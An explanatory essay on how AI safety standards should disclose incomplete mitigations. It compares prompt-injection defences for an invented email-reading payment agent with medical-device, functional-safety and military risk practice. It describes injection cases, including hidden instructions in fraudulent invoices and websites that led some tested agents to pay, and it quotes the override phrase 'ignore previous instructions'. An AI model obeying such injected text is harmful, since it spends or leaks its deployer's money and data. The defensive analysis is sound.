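# How AI safety standards should disclose mitigations known to be incomplete

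## What an incomplete mitigation is and why its disclosure is disputed

An incomplete mitigation is a protective measure that its provider knows will not stop every failure or attack. Many protections around AI systems are incomplete mitigations, especially those meant to stop a language model from following an attacker's instructions. The people who write safety standards must decide what a company has to reveal about the gaps, and to whom. Engineers and regulators in different fields have long answered this question differently for their own products.

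Suppose a company gives its accounts department an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out with software tools. The agent reads incoming email and can pay invoices. Two protections guard against fraud. The first is a machine-learning filter that scans each email for text meant to hijack the agent and catches most of it, but not all. The second is a payment cap. The payment service, which is ordinary code, refuses any payment above $500 and any payment that would take the day's total above $2,000.

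The company and its numbers are invented, but real attackers have targeted email agents. In October 2026 Sublime Security, an email-security company, reported an invoice-fraud campaign whose messages carried instructions for such agents. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes invoices for around $88,000 in the name of a cybersecurity firm, sent mostly to financial controllers. The messages also contained a second message below the first, written in invisible characters and meant for any software that read the inbox.

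### Harm, risk and what remains

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for committees writing safety into standards, defines the basic terms. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. In this example, it is the stolen money. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as an agent that holds payment rights and reads mail from strangers. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a protection can reduce risk by lowering either one.

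A mitigation, or control, is any measure meant to reduce a risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51 calls it a "risk reduction measure". Residual risk is the risk that remains after all mitigations are in place, and the guide holds that every product has some. It discourages "safe" as a label and recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", because buyers are likely to take such labels as a promise that no risk remains.

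The provider develops the AI system and supplies it to others; in the example, it is the software firm that built the agent and its filter. The deployer puts the system to use and decides what it may reach; here, it is the company with the accounts department. Only the provider has test results for the filter, and only the deployer knows how much money is in the account and which strangers write to the inbox. *Controls for agentic systems*, guidance from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, lists both weaknesses in the controls and risks specific to the place of deployment among the common sources of residual risk. Neither party can work out the residual risk alone, which is the practical case for disclosure.

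### Why the filter misses some attacks

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content an AI system reads, so that the system follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. An applicant adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model may comply. Security engineers call this indirect injection because the attacker never has access to the system. In direct injection, the hostile text is in the user's own message.

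SQL injection, an older attack, slipped commands into database queries in much the same way as prompt injection slips them into a model's input. Programmers solved it by setting the structure of the query before inserting the user's text. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that this solution does not work for prompt injection. A parser can use a database language's grammar to tell commands from data, but natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. A filter can therefore only lower the share of attacks that succeed, which is why the UK agency wants organisations to treat prompt injection as a residual risk.

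### Making failure rarer and capping the harm

The filter is a rate-reducing control, which makes successful attacks less frequent but does not limit the harm each one can do. The payment cap is a bounding control, which limits what can go wrong however often the system fails, as long as stated assumptions hold.

The difference shows up under repetition. Let p be the chance that one attack gets past the filter. The filter then stops a given attack with probability 1 − p, and it stops n independent attacks in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is what is left over:

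1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack independently has a 1% chance of getting past a filter, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. That chance passes 50% by the seventieth attempt. Reducing the chance per attempt to 0.1% only delays the 63% mark to about 1,000 attempts.

That calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. It overstates the chance of success for a hundred copies of one email, since a filter that blocks the first copy will probably block the rest. It understates the chance for an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack in response to it, because p rises as the attacker learns. The figures that Narisetty and colleagues quote for one Anthropic model rise from 4.7% at one attempt to 63.0% at a hundred, where independence would give about 99%. The figures still rise with more attempts, and Narisetty and colleagues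 conclude that a defence of this kind "reduces incidents; it does not bound them".

The size of n depends on whose losses are being counted. A small firm might receive a hundred hostile emails in a year. Microsoft (2026) described a single campaign of over a million fraudulent emails that sought payments of nearly $50,000, though it targeted human accounts staff. If a million such emails reached agents behind a filter with a 1% miss rate, about 10,000 would get through. A single deployer can reasonably hope to avoid a failure, but the provider, whose customers together receive all the emails, should plan on failures, as should a regulator.

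Suppose the filter fails completely (p = 100%) and a hundred fraudulent invoices arrive in one morning. The agent tries to pay them all, but the payment service stops at $2,000. A lower p would make the company less likely to lose money that day, but the most it could lose would still be $2,000.

That cap applies per day, however, so the maximum total loss also depends on how long the thefts go unnoticed. An attacker who succeeds daily for a month before anyone reads the bank statement could take $60,000. If an attacker tries once a day for a hundred days, the worst case under the cap alone is a $200,000 loss, but adding a filter with a 1% miss rate reduces the expected loss to at most about $2,000.

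A limit on each payment does not alone limit the total. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* documents websites with hidden text that told agents to buy a $3 software licence. In the security company's sandbox test, which set no spending limits, 4 of 26 models paid. A Zscaler research director suggested in SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* that the attackers may have kept the sums small to stay within agents' usual spending limits. A $500 limit on each payment would allow any number of $3 payments. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) illustrate the same problem with an agent that has permission to restart a service. The rules allow each restart, but enough restarts in a row keep the service down. Their system therefore checks limits on running totals as well as on single actions.

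The cap also has to be set outside the model, where the model cannot change it. If the $500 limit were only a sentence in the agent's instructions, an injected instruction could override it, and the cap would be one more rate-reducing control. A limit in a settings file that the agent can edit has the same weakness.

One control can both limit losses and stop some attacks entirely. The $500 limit caps the loss from each payment and blocks any attack that depends on a single transfer of $88,000.

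Other writers draw similar but not identical distinctions. GovTech separates controls that reduce the impact of a failure from those that reduce its likelihood. But a control can reduce impact without capping it. A fraud alert, for example, may usually cut a theft short but still leave the worst case open. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) separates probabilistic defences from deterministic ones, which aim at guarantees. But a defence can also be deterministic without capping the impact. A blocklist of phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" can give the same answer to the same text every time, but as David C points out, an attacker has endless ways to rephrase.

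### What a bound assumes

The $2,000 figure is correct only if its assumptions hold. Every payment has to pass through the payment service, so the agent must not also hold a company card number. The code has to count correctly, including when two payments arrive at once.

A well-written check on an agent's actions admits far fewer attacks than a naive one. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested such checks against 33 working attack variants. A naive check would admit 18 of them, a hardened one 6 and the strictest 1.

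A spending limit also has to be set correctly. In the system that Du and colleagues built, ordinary code enforces the limits, but a language model first extracts them from the user's request. If the model misreads the request, the code will enforce the wrong limit. Du and colleagues also assume that the request is trustworthy, which fails when a user pastes in text from a stranger.

Finally, a bound covers only the harm it was designed to limit. An agent that cannot overspend may still be able to forward the supplier list to an outsider. It can also write a misleading summary of an email. Narisetty and colleagues note that checks on an agent's actions do nothing about harmful text that a person reads and believes.

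### What a standard has to settle

Someone drafting a standard for this agent must first choose which of four things the provider has to state. The standard can require any combination of them.

| Kind of statement | What the provider would write about the payment agent |
|---|---|
| Existence | The email filter misses some injected instructions. |
| Rate | The filter missed 1% of a named set of test attacks, at one attempt each. |
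| Limit | Payments through the agent cannot exceed $2,000 a day. |
| Conditions | The limit holds only if the agent has no other means of paying. |

A bare statement that a weakness exists is easy to write but gives a deployer little to act on, since it is true of every such filter. The rate in the second row is related to the attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks that achieve their goal, for a stated set of attacks and number of attempts. The two rates can differ because the agent may ignore an instruction that the filter missed. A reader can't use either figure without knowing the set of attacks and the number of attempts, and both figures go out of date as attackers learn. A limit stays useful for longer and a deployer can plan around it, but some harms have no natural cap. For example, a daily limit doesn't reduce the loss once the agent has sent a confidential file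 to the wrong person. The last row is a condition of use, something the deployer must do or avoid for the provider's safety claim to hold.

ISO/IEC advise drafters to prefer verifiable figures. In their example, a standard for a mobile machine's brakes would require a given stopping distance at a given speed, which an inspector can test with a tape measure. No equally simple test exists for an email filter that people are trying to beat.

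The provider must also choose whether to tell the public, only its deployers, a regulator, or an auditor (an outside examiner who checks whether the claims are true). A deployer could use a breakdown of which attacks get through to decide how much money to let the agent access, but a fraudster could use it to choose an attack. A disclosure can also be too long. ISO/IEC tell drafters to leave out unnecessary information because it lowers the value of the safety information that users need.

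Another question is whether a statement may itself count as risk reduction. The ISO/IEC guide sets an order of priority: inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. For the payment agent, a safe design might let the agent draft payments but never send them. The cap is a guard, and a notice telling staff to check every payment is information. The guide counts such information as a risk reduction measure but does not allow it to replace the other two, partly because people might not follow it. A provider that replaces the cap with the notice leaves the deployer's staff to control the risk. If a standard gives that notice full credit, the provider can meet the standard with the notice alone.

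There are four established views on these questions. Medical-device rules require manufacturers to tell users about the significant risks that remain despite design and protective measures. Safety-critical industries expect a failure rate and the conditions under which it holds. Security engineers want to know which protections are boundaries that the vendor commits to defend and which only make an attack harder. The fourth view is that providers should publish less, because attackers also read disclosures and ordinary users soon stop reading them.

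## Telling users what risk remains, as medical-device rules do

Many medical devices harm some of the people they treat. Radiotherapy can redden the skin, and a ventilator can injure the lungs. Regulators accept such devices but require the maker to remove the risks it can, judge whether the rest are acceptable, and then tell users which risks remain.

As with the payment agent, the main argument for telling users is that no one has all the facts, since the maker knows the device's risks and the doctor knows the patient. ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), usually called ISO 14971, leaves some decisions about using a device to practitioners who know the patient's health, or to the patient. Neither can weigh a risk the maker hasn't disclosed. There is also a moral argument, since a person who will bear a risk ought to have the chance to refuse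 it.

A maker might still find it cheaper to describe a danger than to remove it. The medical rules guard against this by putting disclosure last, after the maker has reduced the risks and judged the remaining risk acceptable.

### The order of controls

Under ISO 14971, which ISO confirmed in March 2025, a device maker first writes down the device's intended use and foreseeable misuse. The maker then lists the hazards and, for each situation that could hurt someone, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must reduce any risk that exceeds its own criteria.

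ISO 14971 uses the same order of priority for reducing risk as the ISO/IEC guide. The maker turns to "information for safety", which means warnings, instructions and training, only if safe design and protective measures such as covers or alarms do not reduce the risk enough. Jos van Vroonhoven of Philips, who convened the working group responsible for the standard, explains this order in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*.

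The Bureau of Indian Standards (2023) has adopted ISO's companion guide, *Medical devices — Guidance on the application of ISO 14971* (ISO/TR 24971, 2020), without changes. One of the guide's examples is a ventilator whose software fails and forces too much air pressure into the patient's airway. The safe design is a blower that cannot produce high pressure. The protective measure is an over-pressure valve in the ventilator or the breathing hose, and the information for safety is an instruction to use only the maker's own hose. The blower and the valve are bounding controls because they limit the pressure however often the software fails. The instruction is a condition of use because a different hose might have no valve.

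However, the order does not always put controls that limit the severity of harm first. ISO/TR 24971 counts low voltage as safe design because it limits how bad a shock can be, but it also counts identity checks, which only make unauthorised access to data less likely. An AI provider could similarly argue that training a model to resist injected instructions is safe design, and rank it above a payment cap. An AI standard that borrowed the three steps would have to add that controls that limit the severity of harm come before those that only make it less likely.

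ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety, sets the same order for machine builders. A related standard, ISO 20607, covers the instruction handbook and, according to the Italian standards body UNI (2019), sets out the principles for informing people about residual risks.

Controls can also create new risks, which the maker has to assess. A password protects a defibrillator from intruders, but a forgotten password could cause a fatal delay.

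### Judging what remains

Once the controls are in place, the maker judges each residual risk against the same criteria as before. Those criteria follow from a policy that the maker's top management adopts, taking account of regulations, standards and the state of the art. ISO 14971 itself does not set an acceptable level of risk. If a risk is still too high and cannot practicably be reduced further, the maker may weigh it against the medical benefit, but not against a business advantage. If the benefit does not outweigh the risk, the maker has to change the device, narrow its intended use or abandon it, even if the label discloses the risk.

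Much therefore depends on what "practicable" means. ISO/TR 24971 lets makers consider cost if a control would make the device too expensive to be available, but not as an excuse for unnecessary risk. BSI, the British standards body, which also certifies devices, gives a stricter reading of EU law in *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019). It expects makers to keep adding controls until another would achieve nothing or would worsen the balance of benefit and risk.

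The need to keep a product useful limits risk reduction more strictly than cost does. ISO/TR 24971 gives the example of an electrosurgical unit, whose maker could reduce the risk of burns by lowering the power, but the unit would then be ineffective. A provider could similarly argue that a $2,000 cap would make an agent ineffective for a customer who bought it to pay large invoices.

The maker must also consider all the residual risks together, because several small ones can combine into a large one. It cannot add them up, since a burn and a delayed diagnosis are different kinds of harm and some of the probabilities are rough guesses. ISO/TR 24971 leaves the overall judgement to experts, including people with clinical knowledge.

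For hardware, the maker can often calculate the probability of harm. The guide gives the example of a damaged wire inside a device. The insulation cracks (probability 0.01) and falls off (0.1), someone switches the device on (0.1), and someone removes the cover (0.1). Multiplying these gives a 1 in 100,000 chance that a person is exposed to the live wire. If one exposure in 1,000 is fatal, the chance of death is 1 in 100 million.

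A software fault causes a failure whenever a particular combination of inputs arises and stays hidden the rest of the time. Engineers have no agreed method for estimating how often that combination will arise. Under ISO/TR 24971, a maker that cannot estimate the probability of harm judges the risk on severity alone. If only one factor in the probability calculation is unknown, the maker can cautiously set that factor to 1.

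This rule matters for the payment agent because nobody can say how often next year's attackers will get past its email filter. If the provider sets that probability to 1, the filter does not lower the estimated risk at all, while the cap still lowers it in full. The provider could object that the guide also allows an upper limit for an uncertain probability, and could offer its test results as evidence for one, but the strength of that evidence would depend on the quality of the test attacks.

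Once the maker of a medical device has judged the overall residual risk acceptable, it must use the documents that accompany the device to tell users about the significant residual risks. In 2019, ISO merged its disclosure requirements into one and moved it to this point in the process. The maker decides what users need to know and records its decisions in the risk management file.

### Instructions and disclosures

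ISO/TR 24971 distinguishes two kinds of statement that can appear side by side in a manual. Information for safety is an instruction to do or avoid something to prevent harm. Disclosure of residual risk describes what can still go wrong, so that the user, and perhaps the patient, can decide whether the benefit is worth the risk.

Disclosing a risk is different from giving an instruction such as "Do not remove cover." In one of the guide's sample disclosures, about 10% of patients have blood in their urine or feel pain as the fragments pass after lithotripsy, a treatment that breaks up kidney stones, and about 2% get a urinary tract infection. A patient can use those figures to choose between treatments, but they are not instructions for avoiding an infection.

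The same hazard can call for both a safety instruction and a disclosure of the remaining risk. *Risk mitigation through information*, an article by the medical-device consultancy Johner Institute, uses electric shock as its example. An instruction to unplug the device before opening it protects the technician. But a defective device could still give a shock even if the maker follows every electrical standard, and the user can only decide whether to use the device.

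The four kinds of statement about the payment agent divide in the same way. Three are disclosures: that the filter misses some attacks, how many it missed in tests, and how much the agent can pay in a day. The fourth is an instruction that the agent must have no other means of paying.

ISO 14971 requires stronger proof for instructions than for disclosures. The maker has to verify that an instruction works, for example through usability tests. For a disclosure, the guide advises fitting the detail to the size of the risk and the reader's knowledge.

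Disclosing too many residual risks, or giving too many warnings and instructions, can do harm. A long list of risks makes the important ones hard to spot, and a warning that would work alone is less effective among many others. Instructions can also conflict. For example, staff cannot follow both an instruction never to leave an unconscious patient unattended and one to stand behind a screen while they take an X-ray.

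Makers of diagnostic tests relate to laboratories much as AI providers relate to deployers. The maker leaves the laboratory to control any risk that design or protective measures could not, and provides instructions for doing so. The laboratory director also receives the disclosed residual risks and decides whether they are acceptable. This works because laboratories have trained staff and their own standard, ISO 15189, which requires them to control risks to patients. A company that installs a payment agent may have nobody in a role like the director's.

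### Whether a warning counts as a control

A maker can count any risk reduction from instructions when it decides whether a device is acceptable. The European edition of ISO 14971 ruled this out in 2012, which started a dispute that lasted several years.

In 2012, EU directives governed medical devices, and a maker that followed an officially recognised European standard could presume that it met the legal requirements the standard covered. BSI's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2012) is the British printing of that year's European edition. Its main text is the same as that of the 2007 international standard, but new annexes, the Annexes Z, list where the standard fell short of EU law.

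The annex for the main directive lists seven such points, the last of which concerns warnings. The directive required manufacturers to inform users about residual risks. According to the annex, this meant that the information comes after risk reduction and is not part of it, so manufacturers "shall not attribute any additional risk reduction" to what they tell users.

Device makers had no time to adjust to the new edition of the standard. Team-NB's *Position Paper EN ISO 14971:2012* (2013), from the association of bodies that certify medical devices in Europe, records that this edition replaced the previous one on 31 July 2012 and made it obsolete the same day.

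It is reasonable to distrust warnings because users may not follow them even when they understand them. ISO gives the example of a single-use device with a warning against reuse. In the usability evaluation, users understood the warning and the danger, but some were still likely to reuse the device. A maker that counts such a warning as fully effective is relying on behaviour it does not control.

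Taken literally, however, the 2012 rule had odd results. For example, ISO/TR 24971 includes a sample instruction for patients to press an adrenaline injector against the outer thigh and never use it on a vein. A patient with that instruction is safer than one without it, but the rule would have required the maker to record the same risk for both.

One solution was to distinguish instructions, which can reduce risk, from disclosures of residual risk, which do not. An instruction to pull out the plug, for example, can prevent a shock. ISO (2013) devoted a clause to this distinction in the first edition of ISO/TR 24971. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014) followed, with a note on its cover that the European Commission had not accepted it. According to the Johner Institute, the consensus paper supported the institute's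 view that the annex had confused the two kinds of information.

EU legislators adopted much the same distinction in 2017. Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), keeps the three-step order, with information for safety as the last way to reduce risk. A separate sentence requires makers to inform users of any residual risks. Van Vroonhoven finds no remaining conflict between the Regulation's risk management requirements and those of the 2019 standard. A warning can therefore count as a control if it gives an instruction, but only for risk that the maker could not remove by design or protective measures. The EU AI Act contains similar wording.

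A smaller disagreement remained, because the Regulation covers "any" residual risks while ISO 14971 covers significant ones. BSI pointed out in 2019 that another passage of the Regulation seems to imply that makers need not communicate every residual risk. Until clearer guidance appeared, BSI would accept either a full list or a selection. Makers that chose a selection had to record why they had or had not told users about each risk.

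That compromise would suit AI systems. It keeps the user's document short, and an auditor can still see what the provider left out and challenge the reason.

### What the regulator learns

Medical-device makers tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more about remaining defects than they tell users. The FDA's 2023 guidance *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* recommends that makers list the known defects still in a product, which the agency calls unresolved anomalies. For each one, the maker assesses the effect on safety and effectiveness and gives a risk-based reason for leaving it unfixed. The maker can then give users a shorter list while still disclosing every known defect to the FDA.

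The FDA's 2016 guidance, *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, covers security flaws found after a product goes on sale. It calls a risk controlled if the remaining chance of harm to patients is acceptably low, and uncontrolled if inadequate protections leave that chance unacceptably high.

The FDA offered to waive its usual reporting requirement for uncontrolled risks under four conditions. The flaw must have caused no known deaths or serious injuries. Within 30 days of learning about the flaw, the maker must tell customers, identify interim protections and plan a remedy. Within 60 days, it must distribute a tested fix. The maker must also belong to an organisation that shares information about security threats.

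These deadlines assume that a fix exists, but prompt injection has no complete fix. Within 60 days, an AI provider could still add a cap that reduces the possible harm to an acceptable level. By the FDA's definition, the risk would then be controlled, even though the model would be as easy to hijack as before.

### An infusion pump, from risk file to label

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Suppose that engineers testing a new pump have three times seen it ignore a change of rate, always within a minute of switching from mains to battery power. The screen shows the new rate of 5 mL an hour, but the motor continues at the old rate of 50 mL an hour. The engineers cannot reproduce the fault at will, so they cannot yet fix it. (The pump and its numbers are invented.)

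Three failures on a test bench are a poor guide to how often the fault would occur in hospitals, so the maker assumes it will occur and assesses how severe the harm would be. The patient would receive an extra 45 mL every hour. If the drug is morphine at 1 mg per mL, that is an extra 45 mg, which could stop the patient's breathing.

The safest design, a pump too slow to give a dangerous dose of morphine, would be useless for giving fluids. The maker instead adds a second circuit with its own flow sensor, which stops the pump and sounds an alarm when the volume delivered exceeds what the programmed rate allows by 1 mL. At 45 mL an hour, that takes 80 seconds. The patient receives at most 1 mg of extra morphine before the pump stops.

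The monitor creates a new risk because it can stop the pump, which cuts off the drug. This is dangerous for some patients, who need an unbroken supply of a drug that keeps up their blood pressure. The maker cannot eliminate this risk through design, so it writes an instruction for users.

| Document | What the maker writes |
|---|---|
| Risk file: hazard | After a change of power source, the pump may run at the old rate. Possible death from overdose. Probability unknown. |
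| Risk file: control | A separate monitor stops the pump at 1 mL of excess. Engineers tested it by running the motor at the wrong speed. |
| Defect list for the regulator | Fault seen three times, cause unknown. The monitor limits the overdose. Reason for releasing the pump unfixed. |
| Instructions for users | Wait one minute after a change of power source before changing the rate. Keep a second pump ready for any drug that must not stop. |
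| Disclosure to users | The pump can deliver up to 1 mL more than programmed before it stops and sounds an alarm. |

Before release, the maker has to test the instructions with nurses. If many of them forget to wait the full minute, the maker cannot claim that the instruction reduces the risk and has to rely on the monitor to justify releasing the pump.

The disclosure gives the limit in millilitres because only the hospital knows which drug is in the pump. If the morphine were ten times as concentrated, the extra 1 mL would contain 10 mg, and a hospital might decide not to use this pump for that solution. The disclosure gives no failure rate because the maker does not have a reliable estimate.

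### Attackers and open-ended uses

ISO/TR 24971 has its own infusion-pump case, in which an attacker gets in through a network port that did not need to be open and changes the dose settings. The pump then delivers the wrong dose. The monitor in the invented example would not react, because it compares the flow with the programmed rate, which the attacker has changed.

Attackers also make disclosed failure rates less reliable. One of the guide's examples of a built-in fault is a hepatitis test whose antibody does not detect some variants of the virus. An email filter that misses some wordings has a similar weakness, but a fraudster can read the filter's documentation and choose a wording it misses, which a virus cannot do. The guide notes that the likelihood of an attack through a flaw can rise from "remote" to "every time" once details of the flaw are on the internet.

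Medical-device risk management covers some attackers. Van Vroonhoven excludes most sabotage because makers cannot reasonably foresee it, but includes hackers who break into data and systems. It still makes sense to follow the order of controls against an attacker, and to judge a risk by severity alone. But the lithotripsy style of disclosure would not work, because it depends on a percentage staying roughly true whoever reads it.

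The method also depends on a list of hazards, which is harder to write for some AI products. The list starts from the intended use, which a pump maker can state in a sentence but the developer of a general-purpose language model cannot, because one customer may use the model to write poems and another to pay invoices. The firm that builds the payment agent can more easily list hazards, such as wrong payments, leaked documents and misleading summaries, and work through the controls for each. But it also needs to know how the underlying model behaves under attack, and for much of that it depends on the model's developer.

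## Stating a failure rate and its conditions, as safety-critical industries do

A firm that builds an AI agent on another company's model depends on that company to tell it how the model can fail, much as an engineer who builds a chemical plant's emergency shutdown from bought parts depends on the parts' suppliers. In industries such as chemicals, railways and defence, engineers accept that any protective part will sometimes fail. They expect its supplier to state how often, justify the figure and list the conditions under which it holds.

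A patient who reads that 2% of people get an infection uses that figure to decide whether to have the treatment, while an engineer puts the failure rate into a calculation and adds another layer of protection if the result is too high.

### Integrity levels and failure on demand

IEC 61508 is the general standard for protective systems that use electronics or software. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university text, explains how engineers use the standard to grade safety functions, which are specific protective actions such as closing a valve when the pressure in a reactor gets too high. Each function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4.

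For a function that has to act less than once a year, the measure is the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function does not work when it has to. For a function that acts more often or continuously, the measure is dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
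| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each range includes its lower limit but not its upper one, so a PFD of exactly 1 in 1,000 is SIL 2.

Suppose that the pressure in a reactor gets too high ten times a year, and that the shut-off valve fails on 1 demand in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives the rate of accidents:

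10 demands a year × 1/1,000 = 0.01 accidents a year

A reactor that averages one accident per century has about an 18% chance of at least one over a 20-year working life. A company that runs 50 such reactors should expect an accident every two years on average.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 depends on how often the plant's owner tests the valve. Suppose the valve jams once in 500 years on average, and nobody can tell until the next test. With yearly tests, a jam lasts half a year on average, so the valve is out of action for 1/1,000 of the time. With tests every ten years, a jam lasts five years on average, so the PFD rises to 1 in 100 and the function drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

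For a valve that jams in this way, the multiplication overstates the danger. With yearly tests, a jammed valve would face five pressure rises on average before the next test, and the calculation counts all five as accidents. The first accident would reveal the jam, so the true rate is closer to one accident in 500 years. Ten demands a year is also too many for the PFD column, so the engineer should use the hourly one. One jam in 500 years is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which is again SIL 2.

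An email filter fails differently because it misses particular emails, often without anyone noticing, and each new hostile email has its own chance of getting through. Simple multiplication therefore works better for the filter. If it misses 1% of hostile emails and receives 100 different ones a year, an average of one a year gets through.

Engineers also multiply the failure probabilities of successive layers of protection. Two layers that each fail once in 100 demands would both fail once in 10,000, but only if their failures are independent. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, treats layers as independent only if engineers can show that no common cause could make them fail together. Two email filters built on the same language model would probably not count as independent, since both might miss the same wording.

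### What the safety manual passes on

A supplier that claims to comply with IEC 61508 must give buyers a safety manual. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), guidance from an industry group, includes a 22-item checklist for these manuals. For each way a device can fail, the supplier gives the effect and an estimated rate. The supplier also states the device's service life, the conditions it can withstand, the tests the owner must carry out, the longest allowable gap between tests, and how to report failures to the manufacturer.

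The supplier cannot decide alone which failures are dangerous. A valve that sticks shut is safe if it is meant to cut off fuel, but dangerous if it is meant to let in cooling water. Similarly, the developer of a language model cannot know whether an injected instruction will produce a bad summary or empty a bank account.

The standard requires the supplier to back its claims with evidence. Even so, the 61508 Association warns that engineers can predict equipment failure rates only to within a factor of about ten, and that quoting them to two or three decimal places can mislead. An AI provider that advertised a miss rate of 1.27% could be criticized for the same reason, unless it made clear that the figure described one set of test attacks.

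Many buyers look first at a product's certificate, which IEC 61508 does not require. The certificate's figures may describe a single best-case configuration. The safety manual should give a range that covers all permitted operating conditions, preferably based on the worst. A device with a certificate but no safety manual does not comply with the standard.

Plant owners then check the supplier's estimate against their own experience. They record failures, recalculate the PFD and, if it is too high, replace the equipment or test it more often. A deployer could do the same with an email filter, but only if it had a way to find the attacks the filter missed.

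For software, the supplier describes the assumptions its developers made, the systems the software can run on, and the safe state it returns to after certain failures, but does not give a failure rate.

Suppliers can enforce some conditions of use themselves. Lundteigen describes an industrial controller from the engineering company ABB, whose safety manual restricts how customers may program it at each integrity level. The programming tool will not load a program onto the controller if it breaks certain rules. The provider of the payment agent could similarly prevent its software from starting if it detects a second means of paying, such as a stored card number, so that the deployer has one less instruction to remember.

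### Conditions that move down the chain

A part often passes through several companies before anyone uses it, and each may add conditions. The car and railway industries have formal ways to track these conditions.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, allows a supplier to develop a part, called a "safety element out of context", before it knows which car the part will go into. The supplier has to guess what the car will require and what the rest of the car will do, and it records these guesses as assumptions of use. For example, the maker of a brake-control chip might assume that a separate circuit will cut the power within 10 milliseconds if the chip stops responding. The company that builds the chip into a braking system must check that its design does this. If it doesn't, someone has to change the chip or the braking system, or show that the difference does not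 matter.

Under the European railway standards EN 50126, which covers the overall safety process, and EN 50129, which covers electronic signalling systems, a supplier lists "safety-related application conditions" as part of its evidence that a system is safe. For example, a system might count the train wheels entering and leaving a section of track to work out whether the section is empty. The supplier might require staff to check the track before they reset the counter, because a reset with a train still in the section could let a second train in. The installer can't check the track every time, so it passes the condition to the railway operator, which puts it in the staff rulebook.

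A company that receives a condition must either meet it and show how, or pass it on to someone who can. The payment agent could work the same way. The language model's developer might state that the model sometimes follows instructions hidden in emails, so any system built on it must limit the harm. The firm that builds the agent meets this condition for payments with the $2,000 cap. But the cap depends on the agent having no other way to pay, and only the company with the accounts department can ensure that.

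The method fails if a condition reaches someone who cannot meet it. A model developer could write "check all outputs before acting on them", and each company could pass this on to the next until it reaches an accounts clerk with 400 invoices to process that day. An AI standard could prevent this by requiring each company to confirm that the next company can meet the conditions passed to it.

### Who accepts the risk

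Someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, the size of a risk determines which authority must accept it.

Engineers first rate each hazard by how severe an accident would be and how likely it is. An accident is Catastrophic if it could cause a death or a loss of at least $10 million. In money terms alone, Critical starts at $1 million and Marginal at $100,000, and anything less is Negligible. The two ratings together give the level of risk:

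| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

In the table, the payment agent's cap lowers the severity of thefts, while its filter lowers their probability. With the cap, a day's losses are Negligible, so even frequent thefts are only a Medium risk. Without it, a single theft from the $12 million account could be Catastrophic. A better filter without the cap would move the risk down the first column, but even in the bottom row it would still be Medium.

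A separate category, "Eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist. Engineers can't use it on the strength of training or warnings, however thorough.

Gill's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a conference talk on the new edition, explained who could accept each level of risk under the policy of the time. The manager of the weapons programme could accept Low and Medium risks, a more senior programme executive could accept Serious risks, and the head of acquisition for that part of the department could accept High risks. A representative of the equipment's users also had to formally concur for Serious and High risks. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists a revised edition as current, and that edition still leaves the choice of authorities to the department's instructions.

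The authority has to accept a risk before anyone faces it. Some of the planned protections may not be ready by then, and Gill notes that the authority must judge the risk as it currently stands, without counting them. This is also why the 2012 edition dropped the term "residual risk". Under this rule, an AI provider could not count a filter it planned to release next month.

Acceptance of a risk covers only a particular configuration and use. If a fault or accident shows that the risk is higher than anyone thought, the authority must accept the risk again or stop using the equipment. Grounding a whole fleet is rarely practical, so Gill advises the authority to set a deadline for the fix and warn operators immediately. For an AI agent, a new version of the underlying model would change the configuration, and the provider would have to reassess the risk before release.

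The military can choose one representative for its users because they all belong to the same organisation. An AI provider's customers do not, and the people whose money or data is at risk may not be customers. A standard that used this approach would have to decide who could represent them.

### Faults that do not occur at random

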